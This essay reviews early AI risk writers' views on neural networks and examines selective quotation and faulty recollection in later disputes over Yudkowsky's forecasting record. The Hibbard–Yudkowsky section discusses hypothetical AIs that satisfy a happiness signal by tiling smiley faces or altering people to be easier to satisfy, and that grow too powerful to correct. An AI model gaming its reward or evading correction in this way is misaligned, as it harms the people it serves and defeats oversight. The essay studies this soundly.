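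The cortex looked much harder, and Legg didn't expect neuroscientists to explain it in time to be useful. He guessed that machine learning researchers would instead find a substitute within ten years. The first method on his list was Hinton's deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning. He thought these or similar methods would "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI".

Legg's most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, and his average was 2028. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. A blogger repeated these figures at the time, in December 2009 (Al Fin, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, 2009).

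In the comments on Legg's post, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be so confident when other well-informed people disagreed. Shulman mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on AI and neuroscience who strongly rejected such estimates. "Let's hope that he's right", Legg replied. If Legg meant the probability outside his range to be split equally between earlier and later dates, he was giving only about a 5% chance to dates after 2036. In a 2011 interview, he said he was 90% sure of human-level AI by 2050, which leaves 10%, about twice as much, for dates after 2050. So he seems to have been more confident about the middle of his forecast than about the dates at either end.

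In *The Teenies*, Legg (2010) also made forecasts for the decade ahead. He expected more groups to start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and these groups to become more mainstream and better funded. Some would build small AGIs that learned interesting things but were nowhere near human level. He thought that worry about AI would become less fringe without becoming mainstream. These forecasts were fairly accurate, though AlphaGo made machine learning more visible to the public than he had expected.

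In an undated interview (Despres, *Interview with Shane Legg*), Legg called neural networks with feedback connections "ripe for a revolution" and hoped to be part of it. He also wanted to contribute to AI safety, but found the problem so tricky that he didn't expect to achieve much. In 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked about human extinction soon after human-level AI, he said the chance was maybe 5% or maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

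Legg expected something like deep learning to supply a major part of AGI, and he thought AGI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky's defenders say he held a similar combination of views, but Legg stated both plainly and gave dates. In 2009 Legg described the Singularity Institute as hoping for a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought "betting on one horse" was almost certain to fail, and suggested funding several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress, rather than waiting for a transparent design.

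Legg's choice of method has held up better than his reasons for it. Leading AI systems don't look much like brains, and neuroscience contributed little to the transformer. Some of the other methods on his 2009 list, such as slow feature analysis, have hardly mattered. It is also too early to fully judge his dates. In a more recent interview, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By that standard, his most likely year was apparently too early, but his average may turn out to be about right.

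### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Hibbard focused more on a superintelligence's values than on how to build one. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling such a machine with laws, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligence would find the loopholes. He wanted its basic emotion to be love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise human happiness, a step he wrote elsewhere "should not be difficult". Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behavior led to it.

 

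That remark comes from *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, in which Hibbard also cited artificial neural networks as part of the evidence that minds have physical explanations. In the 2001 column he mentioned networks only once, as one kind of learning machine that researchers were turning to in place of rule-based systems. He expected intelligent machines within about 100 years but did not predict which method would produce them.

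Yudkowsky thought the proposal would be a disaster. By May 2003 he was objecting on the SL4 mailing list that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's test for happiness, and that the AI would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with them. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts long-term effects. In the draft of his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky used smiley faces instead of mannequins, asking whether an AI with Hibbard's values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them. He also told the story of the tank detector.

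Hibbard complained on 5 June 2006 that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's (Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers*, 2006). He added that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and would certainly not mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky replied the next day that the problem was not limited to one network, and that a network the size of a galaxy could have given the same result when used to detect the tanks. He argued that an AI early in its development could not make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have a chance to teach it that they don't count, and that by the time it could make them, it would be too powerful to correct.

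On 7 June, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. The tank detector was not intelligent enough, whereas the smiley-face AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but not to tell a drawing from a person. In his *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called these assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason".

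Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he was discussing a failure of friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling human, but said this didn't mean it would put only the human in the category it valued. He developed the point in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky 2008) by counting the possible categories. In a smaller version of his example, a picture has four dots, each black or white, so it can take 2⁴ = 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort those forms into "smile" and "not smile". If a person labels ten of the pictures, the remaining six can still go either way, so 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting them agree with every label. With pictures of realistic size, the labels leave far too many ways to list.

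Both the examples and the way a network learns affect which of these categories it picks. Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because their own values make the right category seem obvious. He called the neural network in such plans a "magical category-absorber", and compared relying on it to hoping a program would play chess well after seeing some winning and losing sequences of moves. He thought even a perfect concept of a smile wouldn't be enough, because a powerful AI could then wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

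### How each of them pictured a trained network

Hibbard thought recognising happiness was a skill that improves with intelligence. In his message of 15 June 2006, he pointed out that people broadly agree on what counts as human, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as they do if it was reinforced for agreeing with them. Yudkowsky saw a trained network as a rule that fitted its examples and might do anything on other inputs. In his view, more computing power would not reveal which of the rules fitting those examples its makers had in mind.

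Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the 2001 proposal. Under that proposal, engineers would fix what a simple machine had learned as the values of a much more intelligent one. The superintelligence could therefore, without contradiction, understand that a smiley face is not a person and still value it, because the simple machine's mistake would be built in. But Hibbard had already dropped the hard-wiring in a 2004 paper, in which the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. He had reason to be annoyed that Yudkowsky kept quoting the older version. Yudkowsky offered a footnote about the change, but thought the new version had the same flaw, since an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

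Later experience partly supports Hibbard. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that an AI would need extra information in its "prior state" to classify new cases as people want, and training on a huge amount of human writing seems to supply some of this. However, Yudkowsky worried about what a superintelligence would pursue, a problem the boat-racing program shows on a small scale. He never denied that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person.

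In the same exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that reinforcement learning, as he understood the term, was "not, in fact, adequate to intelligence". This is a much plainer judgement about capability than anything in his jokes about earthworms, but it concerns a way of learning that people can use with or without neural networks. It is also hard to judge whether he was right, because companies now combine reinforcement learning with a great deal of training on text.

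The other statement comes from Hibbard, who wrote that "neural networks" usually meant networks without feedback, and that these were certainly inadequate for intelligence. He was happy to be called an advocate of reinforcement learning, but not of artificial neural networks. Yudkowsky used Hibbard to illustrate the dangers of training a network, but Hibbard was at least as dismissive of networks as Yudkowsky was on this point. Whether today's systems refute Hibbard depends on what counts as feedback. A transformer passes information in one direction while computing each word, but then takes that word as input before producing the next.

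Hibbard also told Yudkowsky that anyone who thinks reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence should not worry about whether it is friendly: "If it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat." But Yudkowsky both doubted that it could produce intelligence and worried about whether it would be friendly. This matters for the dispute of the 2020s because his warnings about a method don't show that he expected it to work.

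Hibbard (2012) conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that his proposal had failed, but for a different reason. He wrote that an AI built to value people's satisfaction would modify them to be easier to satisfy. He still thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the smiley faces and called that argument moot. But the error he admitted is close to Yudkowsky's point about permanent smiles, since in both cases the AI changes people to get a better score.

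### Comparing the authors

The table covers what these writers said about neural networks or about training more generally.

| Writer | Remark | How firm | Capability or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Brain-inspired networks could lead to superintelligence, but backpropagation scales badly | Tentative, with a "wild guess" of 2012 for the neuroscience | Capability |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Several routes should work, and loosely brain-like AI may be especially unsafe | Open about the route, cautious about the danger | Both |
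| Legg's thesis, 2008 | Neural networks are one of many techniques that might suddenly advance | Declined to give odds | Capability |
| Legg, 2009 | Deep belief networks or similar methods may do the job of the cortex within ten years | A guess about the method, but numerical odds for AGI | Capability |
| Hibbard, 2001 | Machines can learn to recognise happiness, and engineers can make this their values | Confident, but named no algorithm | Safety |
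| Hibbard, 2006 | Networks without feedback are inadequate for intelligence | Firm | Capability |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | A larger network would make the same mistake if it had the same examples | Firm | Safety |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | Reinforcement learning is not adequate for intelligence | Firm, but he didn't argue for it there | Capability |

The arguments from 2022 to 2026 are almost entirely about Yudkowsky and MIRI. Legg occasionally comes up as an exception, and Hibbard as the target of the smiley-face argument. Bostrom's 1998 paper is hardly mentioned, although he wrote about superintelligence as early as Yudkowsky did and later edited the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter.

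The general claim that early AI risk writers dismissed neural networks doesn't hold once these writers are included. Bostrom and Legg both took networks seriously as a route to AGI, and Omohundro's argument allowed for them. Leaving out the people who expected networks to work would make the claim true only by definition. Legg's work on building AI doesn't disqualify him as a risk writer, since Yudkowsky also wanted to build AGI in those years, and the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute awarded Legg a $10,000 prize.

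More narrowly, it is still true that Yudkowsky, the most influential of these writers, was dismissive and that many of his readers learned the attitude from him. Legg's record makes this somewhat more damaging to Yudkowsky. Defenders can fairly say that networks looked unimpressive in 2008 and that most people underrated them. But a year later Legg, who belonged to the same small circle and had the same worries about extinction, looked at Hinton's work and put it first on his list. Legg may have been partly lucky, since he was also enthusiastic about methods that came to little. Still, his forecast shows that a well-informed person could take deep learning seriously at the time without thinking it was safe.

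## Selective quotation by critics and defenders

Most of this dispute relies on excerpts. Someone copies two or three of Yudkowsky's sentences into a comment and someone else answers with two or three others, so a reader who doesn't go back to the posts has to trust both commenters. Selective quotation means quoting accurately but leaving out words that would change what the quotation supports. Other omissions are not a fault, since every quotation leaves something out.

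A reader can test a quotation by writing down the exact claim it is meant to support, restoring the surrounding sentences, and checking whether the quoted words still support that claim. Writing the claim down first matters because the same words can support one claim but not another.

### Thirty years of "failing"

The most quoted passage comes from "Logical or Connectionist AI?", which Yudkowsky published on 17 November 2008. He wrote that for 30 years neural networks had been "'failing' (i.e., not yet succeeding) to produce real AI". In the next sentence he wrote, "I don't think this particular raw fact licenses any conclusions in particular." He then asked people to at least stop telling him that networks were the new revolutionary idea.

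| Claim | "Failing" sentence alone | With the sentences after it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks had not produced general intelligence by 2008 | Supports it | Still supports it |
| Yudkowsky thought the 30 years showed that networks don't work | Seems to support it | Contradicts it |
| Yudkowsky expected networks never to reach general intelligence | Gives it some support | Gives it much less |
| Yudkowsky was tired of people selling networks as new | Gives it a little support | Supports it strongly |

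The third claim could still be true, because someone can expect a method to fail for reasons other than its record. Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure that Yudkowsky expected networks to fail, and thinks a person who expected this would be four times as likely to write the "failing" sentence as a person who didn't. After reading that sentence alone, the reader should be 80% sure. If the full passage is only one and a half times as likely to come from such a person, the reader should be 60% sure after reading all of it. These numbers are invented, but they show how an omission can mislead people without reversing a passage's meaning.

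The rest of the post makes the second claim even less plausible. Yudkowsky was criticizing people who argued that neural networks would work because symbolic AI had failed. He thought anyone could argue for any new ingredient this way, since all the failed systems would have lacked it. "Ten thousand failures don't tell you what will work", he wrote. If he had then held 30 years of failure against neural networks, he would have been making much the same mistake. His argument therefore depends on the sentence about drawing no conclusions.

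The post also shows that he was willing to make a flat forecast. He wrote that the usual kind of symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon, and that he based this on his own view of intelligence rather than on the record. He made no such forecast about networks, and even wrote that backpropagation turned out to "work well in real life on a wide class of tractable problems". This is praise, although "tractable" leaves open how far he thought the method could go.

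The critics who relied most on the "failing" passage also quoted the sentence that follows it. Bouchard quoted the passage in full as evidence that Yudkowsky had been strongly critical of neural networks. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky wasn't criticizing the advertising instead. Another thought the passage contained a forecast of failure only "on the level of vibes". Turner also quoted the whole passage and liked how carefully Yudkowsky had limited his inference, but still found the overall tone negative. The tone is negative, and it is reasonable to count that as weak evidence.

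Turner relied more on the remark "I'm no fan of neurons", and here restoring the context helps the critics. A commenter using the name Marvin Minsky had argued that even a many-layered network can't tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several, unless it has about as many layers as the picture has points. Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't be surprised if nobody had trained a network to do this, because most networks detect local features and connectedness is a property of the whole shape. He then made the remark about neurons. In context, he seems to be reassuring a fellow sceptic about what networks can do, and he doesn't mention safety. But he was discussing a limitation of the networks of the day, so the remark is still not a forecast about all future ones.

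### The robot that learned to run

Later in the same post, Yudkowsky described a presentation he had seen at a neuroscience seminar. It showed a legged robot, controlled by a neural network, that started out walking and learned to run in about a minute. Its builders had stabilized it in one direction, but he was still very impressed. He had heard that at an earlier showing someone stood up and accused the presenters of speeding up the video.

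Defenders cite Yudkowsky's remarks about one neural network as evidence that he had nothing against networks as such. That is fair, but they sometimes leave out what kind of network it was. It had only about twenty neurons, which its builders understood because they had based them on a detailed study of biology. Yudkowsky added that it hardly resembled the artificial networks people build with backpropagation.

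With that sentence restored, the robot example shows that Yudkowsky liked at least one system that people called a neural network. Readers can infer almost nothing from it about whether he expected a large trained network to work, since he had just distinguished the two. Critics also can't use it to show that he thought trained networks would fail. He brought up the robot because people wanted to sort all of AI into either logic or neural networks, and it didn't fit in either category.

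### Pope's summary and Turner's correction

In his objections to the 2023 podcast interview, Pope discussed cynical experts who had doubted deep learning and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be one of them. He introduced a long quotation from "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" as Yudkowsky's explanation of why he "doesn't expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks". Pope then revised this description in brackets, saying that the quotation more precisely explained why Yudkowsky rejected an analogy with the brain as a reason to expect intelligence.

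The revised wording in brackets describes the quoted words accurately, unlike the first wording. But Pope still used the quotation to argue that Yudkowsky had misjudged what would work in machine learning, and so might also be misjudging how hard it is to make AI safe. That argument depends on the claim Pope had just withdrawn, because rejecting a bad argument for neural networks doesn't show that someone has misjudged neural networks.

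Pope's quotation leaves out better evidence from the same post, in which Yudkowsky flatly stated that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how it would produce intelligence.

One commenter accused Pope of misrepresenting the post, arguing that Yudkowsky was criticizing the AGI enthusiasts he saw around him rather than saying how people would eventually build AI. The commenter thought the post had held up well, because someone whose only plan was to make a network wider would not have reached AGI. This is a fair account of the lines Pope quoted, but the commenter didn't mention the sentence Pope left out, which predicts who will succeed. That sentence would have helped Pope's case, and it is the hardest part of the post to defend.

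Turner's correction in the same thread was more thorough. Turner had originally written of Yudkowsky, "how he confidently dismisses ANNs" (artificial neural networks). When a defender objected that Turner hadn't shown this, Turner inserted the words "on my read" and admitted having done "a bad job of marking my interpretations". Turner then had to show only that this was a reasonable reading of Yudkowsky, not that Yudkowsky had in fact dismissed networks. Turner did not withdraw the criticism. To Turner, the posts still seemed to contain serious mispredictions, and Turner warned against giving Yudkowsky too much benefit of the doubt.

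Turner also quoted Yudkowsky's claim, from a later debate with the blogger Scott Alexander, that nothing people do with gradient descent on 100 quadrillion neurons will produce an AI that looks like an evolved human with a childhood. Alexander had been asking a question about safety, namely whether an AI with the same structure and training data as a human would learn not to steal, or only not to get caught. Quoted without that question, the line could easily pass for a capability forecast. When a defender pointed out the context, Turner replied that the safety claim was the intended target and pasted in a much longer stretch of the debate, so readers could check for themselves.

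### Collier's "hand-coded" systems

In the review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier wrote that the models in Yudkowsky's old posts "were hand-coded, each one running on its own bespoke internal architecture". Collier didn't quote any of the posts, so readers have to check this description against the posts themselves. It fits them only in part.

"Logical or Connectionist AI?" covers several kinds of system that aren't hand-coded in any ordinary sense. Yudkowsky explained how a network learns its weights through backpropagation, and wrote that people could program a Bayesian network in advance or have it learn from unlabelled data. He also cited Google's translation program, which had learned to translate Arabic from a massive collection of text, though nobody on the team spoke the language. He guessed that it used well-understood Bayesian algorithms. Peter Norvig of Google told him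 that the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it. The robot with twenty neurons is the example closest to Collier's description.

Collier may have meant the AI that Yudkowsky hoped to build. But by December 2008, Yudkowsky was imagining a system that would start with less built-in information than a baby and learn most of the rest. "Hand-designed" would be a better word for that, since he wanted people to plan how the system learned but not to type in what it knew. With this change, Collier's contrast with deep learning would be smaller, but it would still hold, because Yudkowsky expected designers to understand their system far better than anyone understands a large network today.

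Collier's next claim, that Yudkowsky saw little potential in deep learning and was highly sceptical of neural networks for years, has much more support. The sentence begins "Like mainstream AI researchers at the time", and anyone who quotes it against Yudkowsky should keep those words, because without them his mistake seems unusual rather than common.

Collier also wrote that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed people would craft AI systems rather than grow them, and that his argument then was that an AI's values would shift suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. A MIRI researcher replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, "To my memory this was never the argument." The researcher recalled a different argument, that nobody knew how to write the right values into an AI by hand, or how to write a process that would arrive at them.

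Neither Collier nor the MIRI researcher quoted the 2006 chapter, which partly supports both. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that Friendly AI must keep exactly the same goal through repeated self-improvement, so Collier had some basis for talking about shifting values. The MIRI researcher also acknowledged some earlier discussion of the problem. But the tank detector in the same chapter learns the wrong thing from the start, without any self-improvement, which supports the researcher's view that keeping goals stable was never the only difficulty.

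The chapter also counts against Collier's claim that Yudkowsky assumed people would craft AI. Yudkowsky recommended crafting it, but his nightmare scenario was that people would be stuck with techniques like neural networks instead. The chapter would support the claim that he hoped people would craft AI. The difference between hoping and assuming matters because Collier was arguing that Yudkowsky's conclusions stayed the same after his assumptions about the technology turned out to be wrong.

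*Contra Collier on IABIED* doesn't respond to the "hand-coded" sentence or to the statement about Yudkowsky's scepticism, but this doesn't imply agreement with either. The researcher who wrote it enthusiastically accepted that the basic dangers of superintelligence don't depend on a particular architecture, and so had little reason to argue about which architecture Yudkowsky once had in mind.

Collier's review has also changed since the MIRI researcher quoted it. The researcher quoted Collier as complaining that the book didn't explain why an "intelligence explosion" was likely, but that sentence now has "fast takeoff" instead, meaning a rapid jump from below human ability to above it. Collier agreed in the comments that the original, more extreme wording had been inaccurate. A reader who compares the two pages today might wrongly suspect the researcher of misquoting.

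### What defenders leave out

One defender in the thread under Pope's objections quoted Yudkowsky's complaint, from "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", that it is bad not to know how your AI works. The quotation shows that Yudkowsky objected to opacity, but safety was not necessarily his only objection, because later in the same conversation he compared building AI without a theory to building a flying machine without the concept of lift.

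He also linked understanding with success elsewhere in the 2008 series. In *Seq Rerun Failure By Affective Analogy*, a later discussion of one of the posts, a commenter quoted the line "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't" and pointed out that it can't be literally true, because finishing a proof about a design doesn't change the design. Perhaps the line meant that a design nobody can vouch for has a negligible chance of working. If so, ignorance about a design was a problem for capability as well as safety.

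The line is limited evidence because it refers to "my AI design." Yudkowsky may have been setting a standard only for his own work, and he accepted that evolution could eventually produce AI without anyone understanding it. Still, the line makes it harder to argue that he wanted understanding only for safety. Defenders who quote only the complaint about opacity give the impression that the success of deep learning weakened none of his reasons, but it counts against one of them.

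Critics could misuse Yudkowsky's remarks about opacity just as easily. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", he wrote that he "would even say that a neural network is more analyzable" than a program that reasons about Socrates with logic. His reason was that a network does more of the real mental work on a computer chip, where he could look at it, while the logic program leaves most of it to the person at the keyboard. Quoted without that reason, the remark seems to contradict his 2006 complaint that networks are opaque, and a critic might use it to argue that he never really cared about opacity. But a network could be easier to analyze than this especially limited kind of program and still be far too opaque for Friendly AI.

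Gwern gave the broadest defence, answering Bouchard's question by writing that Yudkowsky "has never denied that neural nets can work" and mentioning the working examples in the 2008 post. Gwern is right if "work" means doing something useful, but hardly anyone thinks otherwise. If it means leading to general intelligence, the examples don't support the claim, because a running robot isn't generally intelligent. Yudkowsky also insisted in 1998 that people have to program thought by hand, which is close enough to a denial to make "never" too strong.

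Gwern could reasonably answer that Bouchard had asked about 2008, not about a message Yudkowsky wrote at 19. A safer claim would be that Yudkowsky didn't explicitly deny it in 2008. But even that claim doesn't account for the sentence saying that nobody succeeds without an explanation, which implies that people who train networks without one will fail.

Gwern's comment also needs context, because Gwern went on to write that Yudkowsky had been wrong about the timing, as had nearly everyone on LessWrong who looked at neural networks in those years. A critic who quoted only the words "never denied" could make it seem that Gwern thought Yudkowsky had nothing to admit.

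### Careless reports and fair disagreements

A report is careless if the person who made it would have to change it after rereading the passage. Pope's first description, Turner's original wording and Gwern's "never" are careless in this sense, and so is Collier's "hand-coded" as a description of the posts in general. Each can be corrected by changing a few words, and none of these people would have to give up their overall opinion of Yudkowsky. There's no sign that any of them meant to deceive.

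Other disagreements continue even when both people have the whole passage. Turner understood Yudkowsky to be arguing that a mind that wants things as humans do must be as similar to humans as humans are to one another. Turner objected that, by the same reasoning, anything that flies must be as similar to a bird as birds are to one another, and planes are an obvious counterexample.

A defender objected that Turner had dropped part of the comparison. The equivalent of a mind that wants things *as humans do* is something that flies *as birds do*, and planes don't fly that way. Restoring those words makes the argument about flight much more plausible. But a couple of minutes later, the defender acknowledged in a note that one could read it Turner's way. The two disagreed about how general a claim Yudkowsky was making, and his wording doesn't settle it, so quoting more of the post wouldn't have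 ended the argument.

Yudkowsky has faced a similar complaint about his own reporting. In a later essay attacking forecasts based on the brain's computing power, he cited Moravec's *Mind Children* as predicting AGI in 2010. A commenter who had discussed this with him pointed out that the book forecast AGI for 2028. According to the commenter, Moravec expected a giant computer cluster to match the brain's computing power in 2010, and Yudkowsky thought this should have committed Moravec to expecting AGI around then.

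Another commenter called this a lie, which seems too harsh. Someone else couldn't tell from Moravec's graph whether AGI was supposed to arrive when a supercomputer matched the brain or only when a personal computer did. So Yudkowsky's inference may be defensible, but he presented it as Moravec's own forecast and should have added a qualifier like Turner's "on my read".

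## Later admissions and memories as evidence of earlier views

Both sides rely on statements made years later about what Yudkowsky used to think. Some come from Yudkowsky or his colleagues, and others from readers who remember a conversation. These statements are much harder to check than a quotation, which a reader can compare with the original post.

The value of a later statement as evidence about a text from the 2000s depends mainly on which years the statement describes. If Yudkowsky said today that in 2008 he had expected neural networks never to reach AGI, that would be strong evidence of what he believed when he wrote his post about voodoo dolls. It still wouldn't show that the post made that forecast, since readers in 2008 had to understand it without his later explanation. But nearly all the later statements describe the 2010s or early 2020s, so people have to infer earlier views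 from them.

### What Yudkowsky conceded to Fridman

In the March 2023 interview, Yudkowsky told Fridman that "back in the day" he went around saying that just stacking more layers of transformers would not get all the way to AGI. He now thought GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". He said when this happens, you want to notice it and say "oops". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

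GPT-4 showed that Yudkowsky had underestimated how far stacking layers would go. He had also said that it would not go all the way to AGI, and GPT-4 didn't settle that.

A LessWrong commenter cited this interview as proof that Yudkowsky had thought neural nets wouldn't work. Gwern objected that Yudkowsky had doubted only deep learning, one of several waves of connectionism. The commenter then added the quotation but defended the original summary, arguing that Yudkowsky himself had called it a wrong prediction and said that Gwern was more correct.

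Gwern was right about the wording. The transformer dates from 2017, so Yudkowsky can't have been describing anything he said about it in 2008, and "neural nets wouldn't work" is a much broader claim than "stacking transformer layers won't be enough". Collier went further than the quotation allows too, if this interview is the basis for the review's statement that Yudkowsky had admitted his scepticism about neural networks was a mistake.

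The concession is still evidence about Yudkowsky's views in 2008. By 2017 deep networks had won the image-recognition contest and beaten a Go champion. Someone who still expected the leading kind of network to stall after that had probably not been more hopeful about networks when they could barely read handwriting. This inference isn't certain, because Yudkowsky might have doubted transformers while expecting a later design to succeed. But it is hard to believe that in 2008 he privately foresaw the success of deep learning and then lost confidence as the evidence for it improved.

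Yudkowsky's concession to Fridman doesn't depend on his memory alone, because he had also put these doubts in writing before GPT-4. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for something like an advance prediction of recent progress. But he said this wasn't enough to convince him that people could simply extend the GPT design to 300 trillion parameters (adjustable weights), train it on 10 trillion samples, and match human performance.

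While comparing forecasting records, Yudkowsky also listed people who had made correct bold predictions about AI, and included Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, "for predicting that deep learning would work at all". Calling the prediction bold suggests that Yudkowsky hadn't expected the same thing himself, though he may have meant that it was bold by the standards of the field. The remark still supports the critics better than the more famous interview does, because it is about whether deep learning would work and not about how far one design would go.

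He also changed his estimate of how much was still missing. In 2011 he guessed that AGI needed about ten more deep insights. In a 2023 TED talk, his "wild guess" was that something smarter than humanity would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers. The guesses are hard to compare, because they were made twelve years apart and an insight into the nature of intelligence is not the same as an engineering invention. But he had come to think that people could build AGI without most of the understanding he had once expected them to need.

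### A Facebook conversation, remembered and corrected

Bouchard put the question to LessWrong's readers in November 2023 to find out when this change happened. She remembered reading a discussion in a Facebook group, sometime between 2014 and 2017, in which Yudkowsky said that the deep learning revolution had changed his estimate somewhat but that he still didn't think neural networks were "the royal road to AGI". She thought he had also said he leaned more towards symbolic AI, but remembered this less clearly. She couldn't remember which group.

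The answers were also mostly memories. One reader guessed that AlphaGo had changed Yudkowsky's mind, having once heard someone who worked at MIRI say that they watched the matches and he was surprised. Another seemed to remember him writing about it at the time, in short posts and public comments, but wasn't sure where. The first account is hearsay and reports only his surprise. The posts would be much better evidence if anyone found them, because they would record what he thought in 2016.

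Bouchard later repeated the Facebook story in much firmer terms on the Effective Altruism Forum, including in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*.

| | November 2023 | Later comments, before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard's part | She read a discussion | She had an exchange with Yudkowsky |
| When | Between 2014 and 2017 | "2015 or 2016", "2015-2017" or "in or around 2017" |
| Deep learning | Not the royal road to AGI | Not the royal road, or would not lead to AGI |
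| Symbolic AI | He leaned towards it, she thought | He thought it was more likely to lead to AGI, or would do so |
| Her confidence | Clear on the first point, less so on symbolic AI | She remembered it "so vividly" |

The qualification about symbolic AI had disappeared, though she had been least sure of that detail. It was also the most damaging detail, because Yudkowsky had attacked symbolic AI for years. A late preference for it would have meant that he had changed his mind twice without explaining either change.

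In the fundraiser thread, a commenter said that the claim about symbolic AI seemed to be "made up", and quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast that the usual kind of symbolic AI would fail even on a computer the size of the Moon. Bouchard answered that Yudkowsky had said it on Facebook in 2015 or 2016. She suggested that he might have distinguished symbolic AI from the systems people usually call GOFAI, or changed his mind after 2008. Both were possible, and a statement from 2008 can't prove what someone thought seven years later, but it does make the alleged preference surprising enough to need good evidence. The commenter asked her to find the post, and said that if Yudkowsky had said it, this would count against his forecasting record.

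On 18 January 2026, Bouchard added a correction to at least four of her comments within half an hour. She had found the old Facebook comments and realized that she had misremembered some important details of her exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI. She now dated the exchanges to about 2016–2018. She asked readers to treat her earlier recollections as unreliable, crossed some of them out, and linked to a separate comment describing what she had found.

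Critics should therefore stop citing the recollection as evidence that Yudkowsky favored symbolic AI in the 2010s. Bouchard's correction doesn't show that he didn't favor it, because she got important details wrong but may have gotten others right. Anyone who uses the exchanges should quote the old comments, with their dates and the remarks they were answering. The correction also doesn't support the suggestion that she invented the story. She had flagged the weakest part of it in 2023, and she looked for the evidence and published a correction that hurt her own case.

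It isn't clear how the mistake arose. Someone who hears a person doubt deep learning could easily remember them as a supporter of symbolic AI, because those are the two best-known camps. It is less convincing that Bouchard wanted to catch Yudkowsky underrating deep learning, since she herself published a post in November 2025 titled "AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling". Her complaint was that he had changed his mind on a question central to his life's work without explaining why, and this doesn't depend on which method he had preferred before.

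Part of that complaint still holds after the correction. In his concession to Fridman, Yudkowsky said he changed his mind about transformers because GPT-4 did more than he expected. He didn't explain when he began to take deep learning seriously as a route to AGI, or what he had expected to succeed instead.

### Sabien's recollection and Garfinkel's caution

The fundraiser thread also contains a memory that supports the other side. Sabien wrote that Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic about how people would achieve AGI for as long as they had known each other. When Yudkowsky said that some method would not work, he said it with "a sort of casual shrug". Sabien said Yudkowsky has long compared such guesses to predicting the middle of a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You can't predict its moves, but you can be confident that it will win. Sabien added that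 some of Yudkowsky's guesses about methods had turned out wrong, and that none of that had mattered to the larger picture.

Sabien cautioned that this was a personal understanding, not an authoritative account of Yudkowsky. The recollection also supports Sabien's employer, a common weakness in colleagues' memories, and Sabien doesn't claim to have known Yudkowsky when he wrote the disputed texts. "Flat wrong" and the remark about a computer the size of the Moon express definite opinions rather than indifference. Perhaps Yudkowsky became more relaxed about such questions later, or was more relaxed in conversation than in print.

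The admission from inside MIRI that some guesses were wrong may not independently confirm the critics' view. Sabien didn't say which guesses were wrong, and was answering a comment in which Bouchard had stated the Facebook story as fact. Sabien may simply have accepted her account for the sake of argument. If so, a critic who cited both of them would be counting Bouchard's faulty memory twice.

Garfinkel had handled a similar impression better in 2022. A commenter on the post about Yudkowsky's forecasting record objected that Yudkowsky had never said deep learning couldn't work, or that all future AI would look like the Bayesian and logical approach he favored. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had seemed to consider approaches like this not only safer than deep learning, but also generally more powerful or more likely to lead to AGI soon. Garfinkel added that it was "totally possible this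 is a misimpression", was inclined to trust the commenter, who had read more of the old writing, and asked for links.

The impression was at least partly right, since Yudkowsky had written in 2002 that neural networks were no substitute for a general AI of the kind he was designing. But Garfinkel's main argument relied on something anyone could check, not on this impression. Garfinkel had seen nothing significant built on Yudkowsky's 2002 theory in the following decade and a half, although Yudkowsky had apparently expected its successor to let a small group build AGI. That counts against Yudkowsky's judgement about methods, whatever he privately thought of neural networks.

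### Knowing how it turned out

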